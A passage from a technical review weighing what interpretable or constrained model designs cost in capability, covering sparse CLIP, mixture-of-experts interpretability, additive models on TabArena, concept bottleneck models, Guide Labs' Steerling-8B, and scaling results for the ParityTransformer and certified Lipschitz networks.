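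The researchers did most of their interpretability work on a different model, which they trained with two extra penalties to make its features more distinct. Its loss was 2.842 nats, slightly worse than that of the model used for the estimate. Making up that difference would take about a fifth more compute, according to the rough power law for ordinary transformers.

The bottleneck covers only part of the network, because attention still reads the dense residual stream. In early experiments, placing the bottleneck before attention instead of before the MLPs gave a similar loss but less readable features. No one knows how much performance would suffer if every path went through such a bottleneck.

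### When sparse units cost nothing

Sparse activity doesn't always make a network less capable. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for captions, trained so that a matching image and caption produce similar lists of numbers. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) applied a ReLU to each network's final list and made the list 72 times longer, with 55,296 numbers. After training on 2.2 billion image–caption pairs, only about 365 of those numbers (0.66%) were nonzero for a typical input.

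Average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 75.6% on six standard image-classification tests, and by about as much on six tests that require finer distinctions. But accuracy on ImageNet fell from 78.0% to 77.1%, and the model's first choice of caption for an image was correct 59.9% of the time, down from 62.7%. Qin and colleagues suspect that the sparse model concentrates on the main object in an image, while captions often mention several.

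The comparison gives the sparse model extra parameters. If the two networks have the usual widths for this size of CLIP, the longer lists add about 98 million weights to a model of roughly 430 million. But in small-scale tests, lengthening the list helped only when combined with the ReLU, so a dense model might not have benefited from the extra weights. The longer list used all the available memory on an 80-gigabyte processor, so the researchers stopped at 72 times.

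In Sparse CLIP, ImageNet images that activate the same feature have an average similarity of 0.549, compared with 0.485 for the dataset as a whole. Only the final list of features becomes easier to interpret. The computation behind it does not, because the layers that produce the list are as dense as before.

Using tiny experts in language models can save compute. *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) replaced each MLP with a large pool of single neurons and had a router pick a few for each token. The neurons are linear. Adding a nonlinear function to them worsened perplexity from 18.2 to at least 20.6, so the router's selection seems to provide enough nonlinearity. In models with up to 4 billion parameters, this design had lower perplexity than dense models trained with the same number of operations.

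Schug tested interpretability only on a four-layer model trained on children's stories, and mostly looked at which combinations of neurons the router picked. Names activated similar combinations, and so did different forms of "to be". For some words, such as "wore", the most similar combinations came from unrelated contexts. The results don't establish that a single neuron in the pool has one meaning.

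The ParityTransformer and Schug's design both have many units and use few at a time, but the ParityTransformer takes at least eight times the compute while Schug's design saves some, so sparse activity alone can't explain the difference. A likely reason is that Schug's neurons can read anything in the residual stream through learned weights, while the ParityTransformer discards everything that doesn't fit into 48 directions fixed in advance.

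### Are ordinary mixture-of-experts models already easier to read?

Developers who use sparse routing to save compute may also have been making their models more readable without trying to, if the routing separates concepts. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested whether it does on tiny networks like those in *Toy Models of Superposition*. With the total number of parameters fixed, dividing the network into more experts reduced superposition. Dense networks had a loss about 0.03 to 0.08 lower, but the gap nearly closed with many experts. Less superposition doesn't guarantee readable neurons, because features can be at right angles to one another and still be spread across several neurons.

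In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested how well the activation of a single neuron could detect each of 58 concepts, including parts of speech and elements of computer code, in 12 full-sized language models. In mixture-of-experts models, the best neuron often had a nearly perfect F1 score, while dense models did clearly worse. The advantage was larger in models that used a smaller share of their experts on each token. Total size doesn't seem to explain the advantage, since OLMoE, with 7 billion parameters of which 1 billion are active, also did better than a dense model with 7 billion.

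The method favours mixture-of-experts models in two ways. First, Herbst and colleagues report the best result across all layers and experts. OLMoE has 64 experts in each of 16 layers, which gives 1,024 places to look, while the dense model has only its 32 layers. Second, they test an expert only on tokens that the router sent to it. An expert that receives mostly mathematical text can pick out closing brackets more easily because the router has already removed most of the text that could cause errors. This second advantage is partly real, since the expert never runs on the other tokens, but it makes the neuron's meaning depend on the router.

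More fundamentally, the test can miss a neuron's rarer meanings. A neuron that responds to closing brackets and also to some rare, unrelated word would still score high for brackets, because the rare word would hardly appear in the sample. The results are good evidence that more concepts have a neuron that detects them, but weaker evidence that those neurons respond to nothing else.

Researchers also disagree about whether a whole expert has one meaning. Herbst and colleagues describe experts as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. *RouterInterp* presents evidence that an expert handles several separate, fine-grained features, and that explanations based on this idea predict routing much better in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

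### Why a rarely active unit can still have several meanings

None of these designs has been shown to give every unit a single meaning. In the ParityTransformer, positive and negative activations of the same feature usually stand for unrelated concepts, so Mack and colleagues count each feature as two. Even then, automatic descriptions of the features were somewhat less accurate than those of features from SAEs trained on a dense model.

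After their work on SoLU, Anthropic researchers found a reason to expect this. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) argue that a language model's loss rewards units with several meanings even when only one unit can be active at a time, a restriction that makes superposition impossible.

Suppose a network has one unit left for two equally common contexts, and the next token is always "a" in the first and always "b" in the second. If the unit responds only to the first context, the network predicts "a" perfectly there. In the second context it has to use a general guess, which might give "b" a probability of 1 in 1,000 and so a loss of 6.9 nats. The average loss is then 3.45 nats. If the unit instead responds to both contexts and gives each token a probability of one half, the average loss is 0.69 nats. The unit with two meanings predicts much better but is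 harder to interpret.

Adding units removes this incentive, because each context can then have its own unit, but making activity sparser doesn't. This fits the chess experiments, where wider networks were consistently more readable and the sparsest ones weren't. It also suggests that current designs are too narrow. The ParityTransformer has about 33,000 features per layer, whereas the largest SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet found about 12 million live features in one layer. A 1.3-billion-parameter model surely represents fewer concepts than Claude 3 Sonnet, but probably still far more than 33,000. The mask construction has room for 4.2 million directions at the same width, so memory wouldn't prevent a much larger set. Nobody has measured how using them all would affect loss, training time and the readability of the features.

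The benefit also depends on how hard ordinary neurons are to interpret. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the MLP neurons of ordinary language models describe a computation about as sparsely as SAE features do. A circuit with few neurons can still contain neurons with several meanings. But if a small number of neurons already do much of the computation in dense models, a design that takes eight times the compute has less room to improve on them than its developers assumed.

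## What do models that predict through named concepts give up?

Training determines what each feature of the ParityTransformer means, and people describe the features afterwards. In another approach, people choose the concepts first, and the model must predict through them. On ordinary tables of data, where the columns already have names, the best models of this kind have about 4% more error than boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees.

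The loss is much less certain for language models. Steerling-8B scores about 10% lower on average than models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times the compute. Guide Labs, the company that built it, has not reported results for a version without the concepts, so nobody knows how much of the gap they cause.

### One curve per feature

An additive model gives each feature its own contribution and adds the contributions up. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) gives the general form as

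*f*(*x*) = *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + *f*₃(*x*₃, *x*₄) + …

Each *f* is a curve learned from the data, or a grid when it covers a pair of features. A model of loan defaults might add 0.8 for a low income and subtract 0.3 for ten years in the same job, then convert the total into a probability. Plots of all the curves and grids show the whole model.

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a leading additive model. It builds each curve from many tiny decision trees that each use only one feature or one pair of features. Ordinary boosted trees, such as LightGBM and CatBoost, can combine many features in one tree.

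A scoring system is simpler still. It assigns whole-number points, such as 2 for a previous heart attack and 1 for being over 75, which a doctor can add up by hand. Rudin and colleagues class scoring systems as a kind of linear model, and linear models as additive models whose curves are straight lines, so a scoring system can't fit its training data better than the best linear model.

Additive models fail when the answer depends on several features at once. Suppose three switches are each on half the time, independently, and the label is 1 when an odd number of them are on. Knowing the state of one or two switches gives no information about the label, so a model that adds up the effects of single features and pairs does no better than chance.

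### The gap on 51 datasets

Real tables rarely look like the three switches. TabArena, a continually updated benchmark, compares methods on 38 classification datasets and 13 regression datasets (where the answer is a number). *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports the standings of 99 methods in October 2026.

TabArena ranks methods by Elo, a rating based on how often each method beats the others. A lead of 400 points means an expected win on 91% of datasets, and an untuned random forest is fixed at 1,000 (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). The other measure used below is how much lower the best method's error is than that of the method being rated, averaged over datasets.

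| Method | Type | Elo | Best method's error is lower by | Same, regression only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitra-v2 | Foundation model | 1,761 | 8.4% | 3.3% |
| TabAbax | Foundation model | 1,676 | 11.1% | 3.3% |
| RealMLP | Neural network | 1,476 | 15.1% | 7.4% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1,411 | 17.1% | 10.6% |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1,400 | 16.7% | 10.2% |
| EBM | Additive | 1,254 | 20.6% | 16.4% |
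| Linear | Linear | 988 | 33.8% | 38.7% |

The foundation models are networks pretrained on many tables. They take a new table's labelled rows as input and predict the labels of the other rows without retraining. They ran with default settings, while the other methods listed in the table are tuned ensembles.

LightGBM's lead of 156 points over EBM means that it should win on about 71% of datasets, but usually by a small margin. The error figures imply that EBM's error is about (1 − 0.171)/(1 − 0.206) = 1.04 times LightGBM's. For two-class problems, TabArena measures how often a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. If LightGBM did this 90% of the time, 4% more error would bring EBM to 89.6%. These conversions are rough because the percentages are averages over different datasets.

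The gap is wider in regression, where EBM's error is about 7% higher than LightGBM's. It is also wider against the newest opaque models, with EBM's error about 12% higher than TabAbax's across all the datasets. When *TabArena* (2025) introduced the benchmark, the best method's error was only 14.4% lower than EBM's, though that figure may not cover the same datasets. EBM also took about three times as long as LightGBM to train and tune, but it made predictions about 13 times faster.

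Linear models have about 25% more error than LightGBM, which is probably a fair estimate of the minimum loss from using a scoring system on a typical TabArena dataset. Older evidence was more favorable to simple models. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand's finding that they often had over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes additive models as competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets.

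An additive model's curves show exactly what it computes, but they may not describe the world correctly. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) found that different training methods can produce equally accurate additive models whose curves contradict one another, as the Rashomon-set argument would predict. Models that used only a few features could also miss patterns in the data and treat rare groups unfairly. Chang and colleagues judged tree-based additive models, which include EBM, the most trustworthy.

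### When the named features miss something

The loss can be much larger when people have to design the features themselves. In *Protein structural superfamily classification using hand-crafted and language model features*, Machingal, Busi and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise 45 protein superfamilies. Some classifiers used features that biologists can interpret, and others used the activations of a protein language model, a network trained on protein sequences much as other language models are trained on text.

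Because few proteins belong to any one superfamily, a classifier that always answered "no" would be right most of the time. Machingal and colleagues therefore scored each classifier by averaging the share of members it recognised and the share of non-members it rejected, so that always answering "no" would score 50%. Classifiers using the best language-model features scored 90% to 99%, beating those using hand-crafted features by 8% to 21%.

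Every classifier was linear, so the gap comes from the features, not from how the classifier combined them. The language model had picked up information that the biologists' features left out. The researchers narrowed the gap with a new hand-crafted feature that records how far apart a protein's touching parts are in its sequence. It scored about 88%, and for two superfamilies it recovered structural traits that biologists already knew.

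### Concepts as a layer in a network

A photograph, unlike a table, has no named columns, so a network that predicts through named concepts must first work out which ones are present. Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model to do this in 2020. One part of the network turns the input into scores for concepts that people have labelled, and another part predicts the answer from those scores alone. Training penalises errors in both the concepts and the answer. A user can see which concepts led to a prediction and correct any that are wrong.

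Koh and colleagues tested bottleneck models on photographs of 200 bird species, labelled with attributes such as wing colour. An ordinary network misidentified about 17.5% of the birds. The bottleneck model misidentified about 20% when its two parts were trained together and about 24% when they were trained separately. On knee X-rays, the bottleneck models did about as well as ordinary networks.

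Training the parts together allows leakage, in which a concept score carries information beyond the concept it is named for. Suppose neither sparrows nor crows have red wings. The network could give sparrows a "red wings" score of 0.01 and crows a score of 0.03. Both scores mean "no", but the next layer can use the difference to tell the birds apart. The explanation would then look sensible but leave out the real reason for the answer.

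In separate training, the second part learns from the true labels, so it can't learn to use such differences. Leakage may therefore explain some of the four-point gap between the two results. If so, a strict bottleneck gives up more than the 20% figure suggests.

Later designs recovered accuracy by letting more information through the bottleneck. Concept embedding models give each concept a list of numbers instead of a single score, which also makes more leakage possible. In 2024, Ismail and colleagues added a channel to models that generate images or text. It carries everything the labelled concepts don't cover, with a penalty for repeating information from those concepts.

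All these models need labelled concepts. Li and Huai (2026) say in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* that the expert knowledge and labour needed for labelling have limited the models' use. Language models can do the labelling instead, but they make mistakes, so Li and Huai's method estimates how reliable each label is and accounts for this in training.

### Concept bottlenecks for text

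Early concept bottlenecks for text were mostly document classifiers. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) describes a predecessor that used GPT-4 to label the concepts in each text and a linear model to predict the class from those concepts. The paper's own method doesn't need GPT-4 labels, handles datasets of more than 500,000 texts and can also generate text.

These models had small vocabularies of concepts. Madsen and colleagues cite a 2025 project that sorted news articles using concepts including world, sport and business news. These concepts are nearly the same as the categories, so they explain little about why an article belongs in one. A general language model needs concepts for almost anything people write about, and Madsen and colleagues found no suitable vocabulary.

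### Labelling a trillion tokens

Guide Labs built its own vocabulary with a system called Atlas. It split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short chunks, and a language model with 24 billion parameters gave each chunk about 10 to 15 tags. After removing duplicates, Atlas had 14 million tags, which it grouped into 80,000 clusters. It discarded about 17,000 incoherent clusters and had a language model name the rest. It then merged those with nearly the same meaning, which left 33,732 concepts.

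A smaller network then learned to assign the concepts and labelled the whole training collection, about 11 billion chunks totalling 1.5 trillion tokens. Madsen and colleagues don't report how much compute this took, but running the network's 0.6 billion parameters over that many tokens would take about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, or 2.4% of the compute used to train Steerling-8B. Tagging the original sample would add perhaps another 1%. The labelling therefore took little compute, although designing and checking the system also took people's time.

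The labels are noisy. A language model rated the relevance of the assigned concepts to new chunks at an average of 2.94 on a scale from 1 to 5. In a small study of the vocabulary, people tried to name each concept from its most typical words alone. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and called 17% incoherent. In blind ratings by people, the Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. So the names fit the words well, but some concepts have no clear meaning.

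### How Steerling-8B splits a prediction

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. It works on blocks of 64 tokens and can fill them in any order. Madsen and colleagues chose this design partly because the model is trained on masked tokens, so they can estimate how much a word in the prompt mattered by comparing it with a mask.

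The concept module sits between the transformer and the output layer. It takes the transformer's final list of numbers for a token, *h*, and splits it into three parts:

*h* = *k̂* + *û* + ε

The known part, *k̂*, is a sum of directions for the named concepts, each multiplied by a score between 0 and 1. The unknown part, *û*, is a similar sum over about 100,000 concepts that the model forms by itself. The residual, ε, is whatever remains.

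The output layer gives every possible token *y* a score, called a logit, by multiplying *h* by a list of weights *W*ᵧ. Because this step is linear, the logit splits in the same way:

logit of *y* = *k̂* · *W*ᵧ + *û* · *W*ᵧ + ε · *W*ᵧ

The known and unknown terms each split further into one contribution per concept. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute to each token, so a user has at most 160 contributions to inspect.

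The split is exact because the residual is defined as *h* − *k̂* − *û*, so it would be exact even if the concept directions were random. Whether the split explains anything depends on how much information the residual carries and whether the concepts mean what their names suggest.

### Training the concepts to mean something

Four losses train the model together. The language loss rewards filling in the right tokens. The concept loss rewards finding the labelled concepts in each chunk. The labels don't mark which token expresses a concept, so the module combines its scores *k*ₜ over the chunk's masked tokens:

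probability that the concept is present = 1 − ∏ (1 − *k*ₜ)

Token scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 give a probability of about 93%, so one high-scoring token is enough to make the probability high. A reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to represent what the labelled ones leave out, which shrinks the residual. An independence loss discourages the known and unknown parts from carrying the same information.

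Two further steps push the model to use the concepts. Training randomly drops the residual, so the model can't always depend on it. The module also replaces some of its own concept scores with the true labels, which limits leakage. The share replaced falls from 100% to 50% during pretraining. In a small test model, letting the share fall to zero had no effect on capability, but the match between concept names and the words the concepts favoured dropped from about 3.7 out of 5 to 2.6. Ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed this drop.

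The reported concept loss of 0.002 is weak evidence that the model finds the right concepts. The labelling network assigned about eight of the 33,732 concepts to each chunk in a test sample. A model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, would have a loss of about 0.0023. Because the published figure is rounded, the real model could be noticeably better than this or hardly better at all. The score for matching names to words, 3.77 out of 5 before instruction tuning, is more informative.

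### Benchmarks without a twin

Guide Labs announced its model in February (*Steerling-8B*, 2026), and the company's June technical report compared it with six open models. The table shows accuracy in per cent. In HellaSwag, models choose the most likely continuation of a passage. MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects, and GSM8K contains school maths problems.

| Model | HellaSwag | MMLU | GSM8K | Average of seven tests |
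|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 70.3 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 76.0 | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 75.4 | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 81.2 | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 70.5 | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 79.1 | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 83.8 | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

The six averages have a mean of 57.8, so Steerling-8B is 6.2 points, or about 11%, lower. It is 23% behind OLMo 2 but slightly ahead of the two weakest models. Its lead over those two comes entirely from the two maths tests. On the other five tests, it averages 61.8%, while each of those two models averages about 64%.

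The gap is larger after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. On a different set of six tests, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% and five peers averaged 45.4%, a relative shortfall of 26%.

The concepts are only one possible cause. The peers had 2 to 16 times the compute, and Guide Labs also made mistakes that had little to do with concepts. Late in pretraining, its schedule masked so much of the text that the MMLU score fell about a quarter from its peak. Only slightly more than 100 billion of the 1.2 trillion tokens were maths or code. Training on a further 150 billion tokens, with less masking and more maths and code, raised MMLU from 29.8% to 46.4% and GSM8K from 14.0% to 44.4%.

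LLaDA is the closest match to Steerling-8B, because it is also a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. The two score about the same on HellaSwag. Steerling-8B scores higher on tests of physical common sense and school science, but much lower on MMLU and maths. Less training and less maths text could easily explain this pattern, but the results don't rule out that predicting through named concepts also lowered the scores.

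Measuring that loss would require comparing the model with an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same text and schedule but without the concept module. Madsen and colleagues don't report such a model. They trained matched pairs only in their much smaller scaling experiments.

In one small test, Guide Labs removed the residual from a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, so that every prediction had to pass through the known and unknown concepts. Accuracy on HellaSwag fell from about 36% to 31%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance. Guide Labs therefore kept the residual. A model limited to the known concepts would presumably lose more accuracy, since it would have neither the residual nor the unknown concepts.

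### What the module leaves unexplained

The module reads only the transformer's final state, and dozens of earlier layers may already have determined the answer. If the model is about to write "goal", the football concept may be active because of that choice, and the module can't show how the earlier layers made it. This seriously limits its use for checking a model's reasoning. The concepts also mostly describe what a text is about, and only 8 of the 33,732 labels concern alignment. For a misleading answer about medicine, the module could list accurate medical concepts and give no sign that the answer was misleading.

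Much of the prediction may also come from outside the named concepts, since the 0.876 share that passes through the module includes the unknown concepts. That score also sums the sizes of the contributions and ignores their signs. If the known concepts added 10 to a logit, the unknown ones subtracted 9 and the residual added 1, the score would be 0.95, even though the concepts' net effect would only equal the residual's.

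Madsen and colleagues reply that they never promised to explain the whole network. They call a model inherently interpretable if it gives reliable answers to certain questions, such as which concepts contributed to an output, and reports the part it can't explain. They say this doesn't cover every neuron or attention head. The definition is reasonable, and the module meets part of it because the contributions add up to the logit. But it is weaker than the claim in Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* that the module "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". The unknown concepts have no names when training ends, and the residual is not made of concepts.

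A commenter in a forum discussion of *Steerling-8B* worried that training concept scores to match labels could make the model look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. Steering experiments partly address this. Guide Labs added a concept's direction to the model's activations and had a language model rate the resulting text from 0 to 2. After the model was trained for steering, its text averaged 1.25 for the concept's presence and 1.06 for writing quality. Asking an earlier version of the model to write about the concept worked about as well overall. The directions can therefore change what the model writes, but steering adds them in many layers at once, so it doesn't test whether the concepts listed for an ordinary prediction caused it.

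There is still little evidence from outside Guide Labs. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) used Steerling-8B in a medical study and concluded that mechanistic methods could not correct language models' errors. But it describes the 33,732 concepts as a curated medical collection, whereas only 8% of the Atlas vocabulary is medical, so the study may not be a fair test of the model. Guide Labs also has a commercial interest in the answer, because in June 2026 it launched Clarity, a product that gives users access to Steerling-8B and would be harder to sell if a matching opaque model did much better.

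## Does the cost shrink as models grow?

Steerling-8B has no matching model without the concept module, but comparing networks trained at several smaller sizes can at least show whether the capability lost to a constraint increases or decreases as models grow.

Studies so far clearly show that a fixed-length list of concepts or features takes up a smaller share of a larger network. Whether the compute multiplier also falls is much less certain. In image classification, larger certified networks often have higher standard and certified accuracy, but researchers rarely train ordinary networks of the same sizes for comparison.

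### Growing, fixed or shrinking

Loss can be plotted against training compute on logarithmic axes, with one line for ordinary networks and a higher line for constrained ones. The horizontal distance between the lines at a given loss gives the compute multiplier. The multiplier is fixed if the lines are parallel, grows if they spread apart, and shrinks if they converge.

The gap in loss between two networks trained with equal compute can be misleading, because loss has a floor. Suppose an ordinary network is 1 nat above the floor, and each tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of that excess. A constrained network that always needs 10 times the compute to reach the same loss is then 1.43 nats above the floor, so the gap is 0.43 nats. After a thousandfold increase in compute, the two networks are 0.34 and 0.49 nats above the floor. The gap has shrunk by about two thirds, even though the constrained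 network still needs 10 times the compute.

A constraint could also raise the lowest loss a network can reach, for example by discarding information that the prediction needs. As the unconstrained network improved, the constrained one would need more and more extra compute to match it, until no amount was enough.

### The Guide Labs scaling experiment

Madsen and colleagues trained four families of language models: ordinary next-token predictors, diffusion models, and a version of each with the concept module. For each family, they estimated the best loss at four compute budgets, which ranged from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations without the module and from 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ with it. The table shows how fast each family's loss fell with compute and the fitted lower limit on that loss.

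| Family | Loss exponent | Floor in nats (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token, ordinary | −0.060 | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Next-token, with concepts | −0.070 | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion, ordinary | −0.053 | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion, with concepts | −0.072 | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that the concepts impose a small, fixed offset rather than a growing penalty. But the offset they describe is in the exponents, which are the slopes of the lines, so the distance between the lines keeps changing.

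Taken literally, the exponents imply that the gap in loss shrinks and then disappears as compute grows. A next-token model with concepts that started with a loss 5% higher than an ordinary model's would catch up after compute grew about 130-fold, and would then overtake it. A diffusion model with concepts would close the same gap after compute grew only about 13-fold.

Random scatter can't easily explain the difference in slope, since the 90% intervals for the exponents don't overlap within either pair. The difference in budgets doesn't explain it either, because lines flatten as they approach the floor, so the concept families' larger budgets should have made their slopes shallower.

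### A handicap for the smallest models

Madsen and colleagues give a reason not to extend these lines. Every concept model has the same library of 33,732 named concepts, regardless of the size of the rest of the network. This handicaps the smallest models, which raises the left end of the line and makes it steeper.

The next table shows the size of the handicap. Its shares of arithmetic come from applying the paper's formula for operations per token to each network's dimensions.

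| Network without the module | Module's share of parameters | Module's share of arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million parameters | 89% | 66% |
| 85 million | 55% | 34% |
| 400 million | 26% | 16% |
| 1.5 billion | 12% | 9% |
| 8 billion | 4% | 3% |

The part of the cost that comes from the module's extra computation shrinks as models grow. In the smallest network, the module does two thirds of the arithmetic, so a fixed compute budget is enough for only a third as much training text. At 8 billion parameters, the module reduces the amount of text by only 3%.

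The module's share of the parameters shrinks because the concept library stays the same size. The module grows in proportion to the network's width, while the rest of the network grows with its depth and the square of its width. Steerling-8B would need a library of roughly 6.5 million concepts for its module to have the same share of parameters as in the smallest network. If larger models know more things that people would want named, a fixed library covers a smaller share of what they know.

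The falling overhead of the module's arithmetic may not explain all of the steepening. If the best network grew from 200 million to 1.5 billion parameters across the concept families' budgets, the rough power law for ordinary transformers implies that the falling overhead would lower the loss by about 1%. The steeper next-token slope lowers it by about 3.5% over the same range. Small networks may also be bad at learning 33,732 concepts, or the concept labels may help larger networks more. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and a library that grew with the network would be a better test.

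The concept families also seem to need larger networks. According to the fitted exponents, a thousandfold increase in compute calls for a next-token model 38 times larger without concepts and 73 times larger with them. Larger networks take more compute to run.

### What the floors and the 8B forecast add

The fitted floors are even less reliable than the slopes. Taken literally, they mean that a next-token model with concepts could eventually predict text 0.66 nats better than an ordinary model with unlimited compute. Much more likely, the small models' handicap made improvement with scale look steep, and the fit extrapolated that trend. For diffusion models, the floor also depends on how researchers estimate the loss. Four methods applied to the same ordinary models gave floors from 1.9 to 3.4 nats.

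Madsen and colleagues also used the small diffusion models with concepts to forecast the loss of Steerling-8B, which was trained with about 250 times more compute than the largest budget in the experiment. The forecast was 2.61 nats and the measured loss was 2.72. This is good evidence that the loss of concept models keeps falling fairly predictably as the models grow.

The forecast is weak evidence about how much the concepts reduce performance, because it used only concept models and so doesn't predict what an ordinary model would have achieved. Its error of 0.11 nats is small, but at the fitted slope it corresponds to about a 1.8-fold difference in compute, so a constraint that required 50% more training compute could easily go unnoticed.

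The result also applies only to a fairly weak constraint, because the residual still carries any information the concepts don't capture. Madsen and colleagues kept the residual partly because they didn't know how the harm from removing it would grow with scale.

### Do larger models become easier to interpret?

All four concept scores improved with compute in both families. Madsen and colleagues forecast Steerling-8B's scores twice, once from compute alone and once from the network's size and the amount of text.

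| Score | Forecast from compute | Forecast from size and text | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of prediction through the module (higher is better) | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Match between concept names and words, out of 5 | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |
| Overlap between named and unnamed concepts (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Madsen and colleagues emphasise that the overlap between named and unnamed concepts was lower than the forecast from compute. But the overlap was more than twice the forecast from size and text, one that fits the small models much better. The match between names and words was slightly below both forecasts.

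The upward trend in the small models still looks real. It means the module gets better at its own job, such as keeping named and unnamed concepts apart, as the network grows. None of the scores measures whether the dozens of layers before the module become easier or harder to understand.

### The ParityTransformer at two sizes

The ParityTransformer is a stricter test because its MLPs can read only a few active features. Mack and colleagues trained it at two sizes and compared each with a dense model of the same size and nearly the same loss.

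| Overhead relative to the dense model | 203 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 9.4 times | 6.7 times |
| Time per token | 1.47 times | 1.22 times |
| Total | 13.8 times | 8.2 times |

The fall may be slightly larger than it looks. The small ParityTransformer ended with a loss 0.7% higher than its dense partner's, while the large one ended 0.7% lower. Adjusting both to equal loss with the rough power law gives totals of about 15.6 for the small model and 7.3 for the large one.

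However, the two comparisons differ in tokens per parameter as well as size. Both ParityTransformers trained on 20 billion tokens, which is nearly 100 per parameter for the small one and 15 for the large one. A small network learns less and less from each extra token, so the small model may have needed so much text because it was close to the limit of what it could learn. Giving the large model the same number of tokens per parameter would take about 130 billion tokens, and its overhead might look larger.

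The choice of dense model matters even more. At 1.3 billion parameters, comparing against a dense run with a different learning-rate schedule would reduce the total from 8.2 to about 3.6, a bigger change than between the two model sizes.

The fall in time overhead per token has a simpler explanation, the same one as for the concept module. Judging by the size of the equivalent learned libraries, both networks have about 33,000 features per layer, and selecting from them takes a smaller share of the total time in a wider network. At the larger size, a version with about four times as many features takes 1.55 times as long per token as the dense model, compared with 1.47 times for the small network with 33,000. If the number of features had to grow that much with the network, the time overhead wouldn't have fallen.

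The measured overhead was lower at the larger size, but two points are too few to determine the shape of the curve. A straight line through them on logarithmic axes would reach an overhead of 1, meaning no extra compute, at around 2 trillion parameters, but a curve that levels off just below 8 would fit them equally well.

However, when Elhage and colleagues used SoLU without LayerNorm, so that little information could bypass the readable neurons, larger models lost more performance than small ones.

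### Larger certified networks

For provable robustness, the best evidence on the effect of model size comes from LipNeXt, the Lipschitz-constrained image classifier. Hu and colleagues trained it on 400 of ImageNet's classes and certified it at an ℓ2 radius of 1. They kept the depth at 32 layers and increased the width from 1,024 to 4,096, making the network about 16 times larger. Standard accuracy rose from 40.5% to 51.7%, and certified accuracy rose from 22.9% to 30.0%. Each doubling in size added about 1.8 points of certified accuracy, and the gains showed no sign of slowing.

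Adding layers helped less. With the width fixed at 2,048, going from 8 layers to 32 raised certified accuracy from 22.4% to 26.2%, and going from 32 to 128 added only 0.6 points. On all 1,000 classes, doubling the network from one to two billion parameters added 1.3 points of certified accuracy at a radius of 1.

An older design improved at a similar rate. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) reports that enlarging a Lipschitz network from 2.6 million to 41.3 million parameters added 6 points of certified accuracy, or about 1.5 points per doubling in size.

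On smaller datasets, a larger network can do worse. The table shows LipNeXt's CIFAR-10 results as percentages, with and without extra training images from a diffusion model.

| Parameters and training images | Standard | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million, original images | 81.5 | 71.2 | 45.9 |
| 256 million, original images | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 |
| 256 million, with generated images | 88.2 | 79.2 | 54.9 |
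| 512 million, with generated images | 92.7 | 81.7 | 55.8 |

When trained only on the original images, the network that was four times larger certified fewer images at the larger radius. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since even larger networks kept gaining standard accuracy while their certified accuracy fell. Adding generated images raised certified accuracy at the larger radius by 11.6 points without any change in network size. Also doubling the network's size raised it by less than one more point, but raised standard accuracy by 4.5 points.

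### Why robust networks need more data

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, trained Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, making more passes through the smaller subsets to keep compute equal. Each doubling of the data added about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. More compute without more data also helped, but much less, and the gains levelled off.

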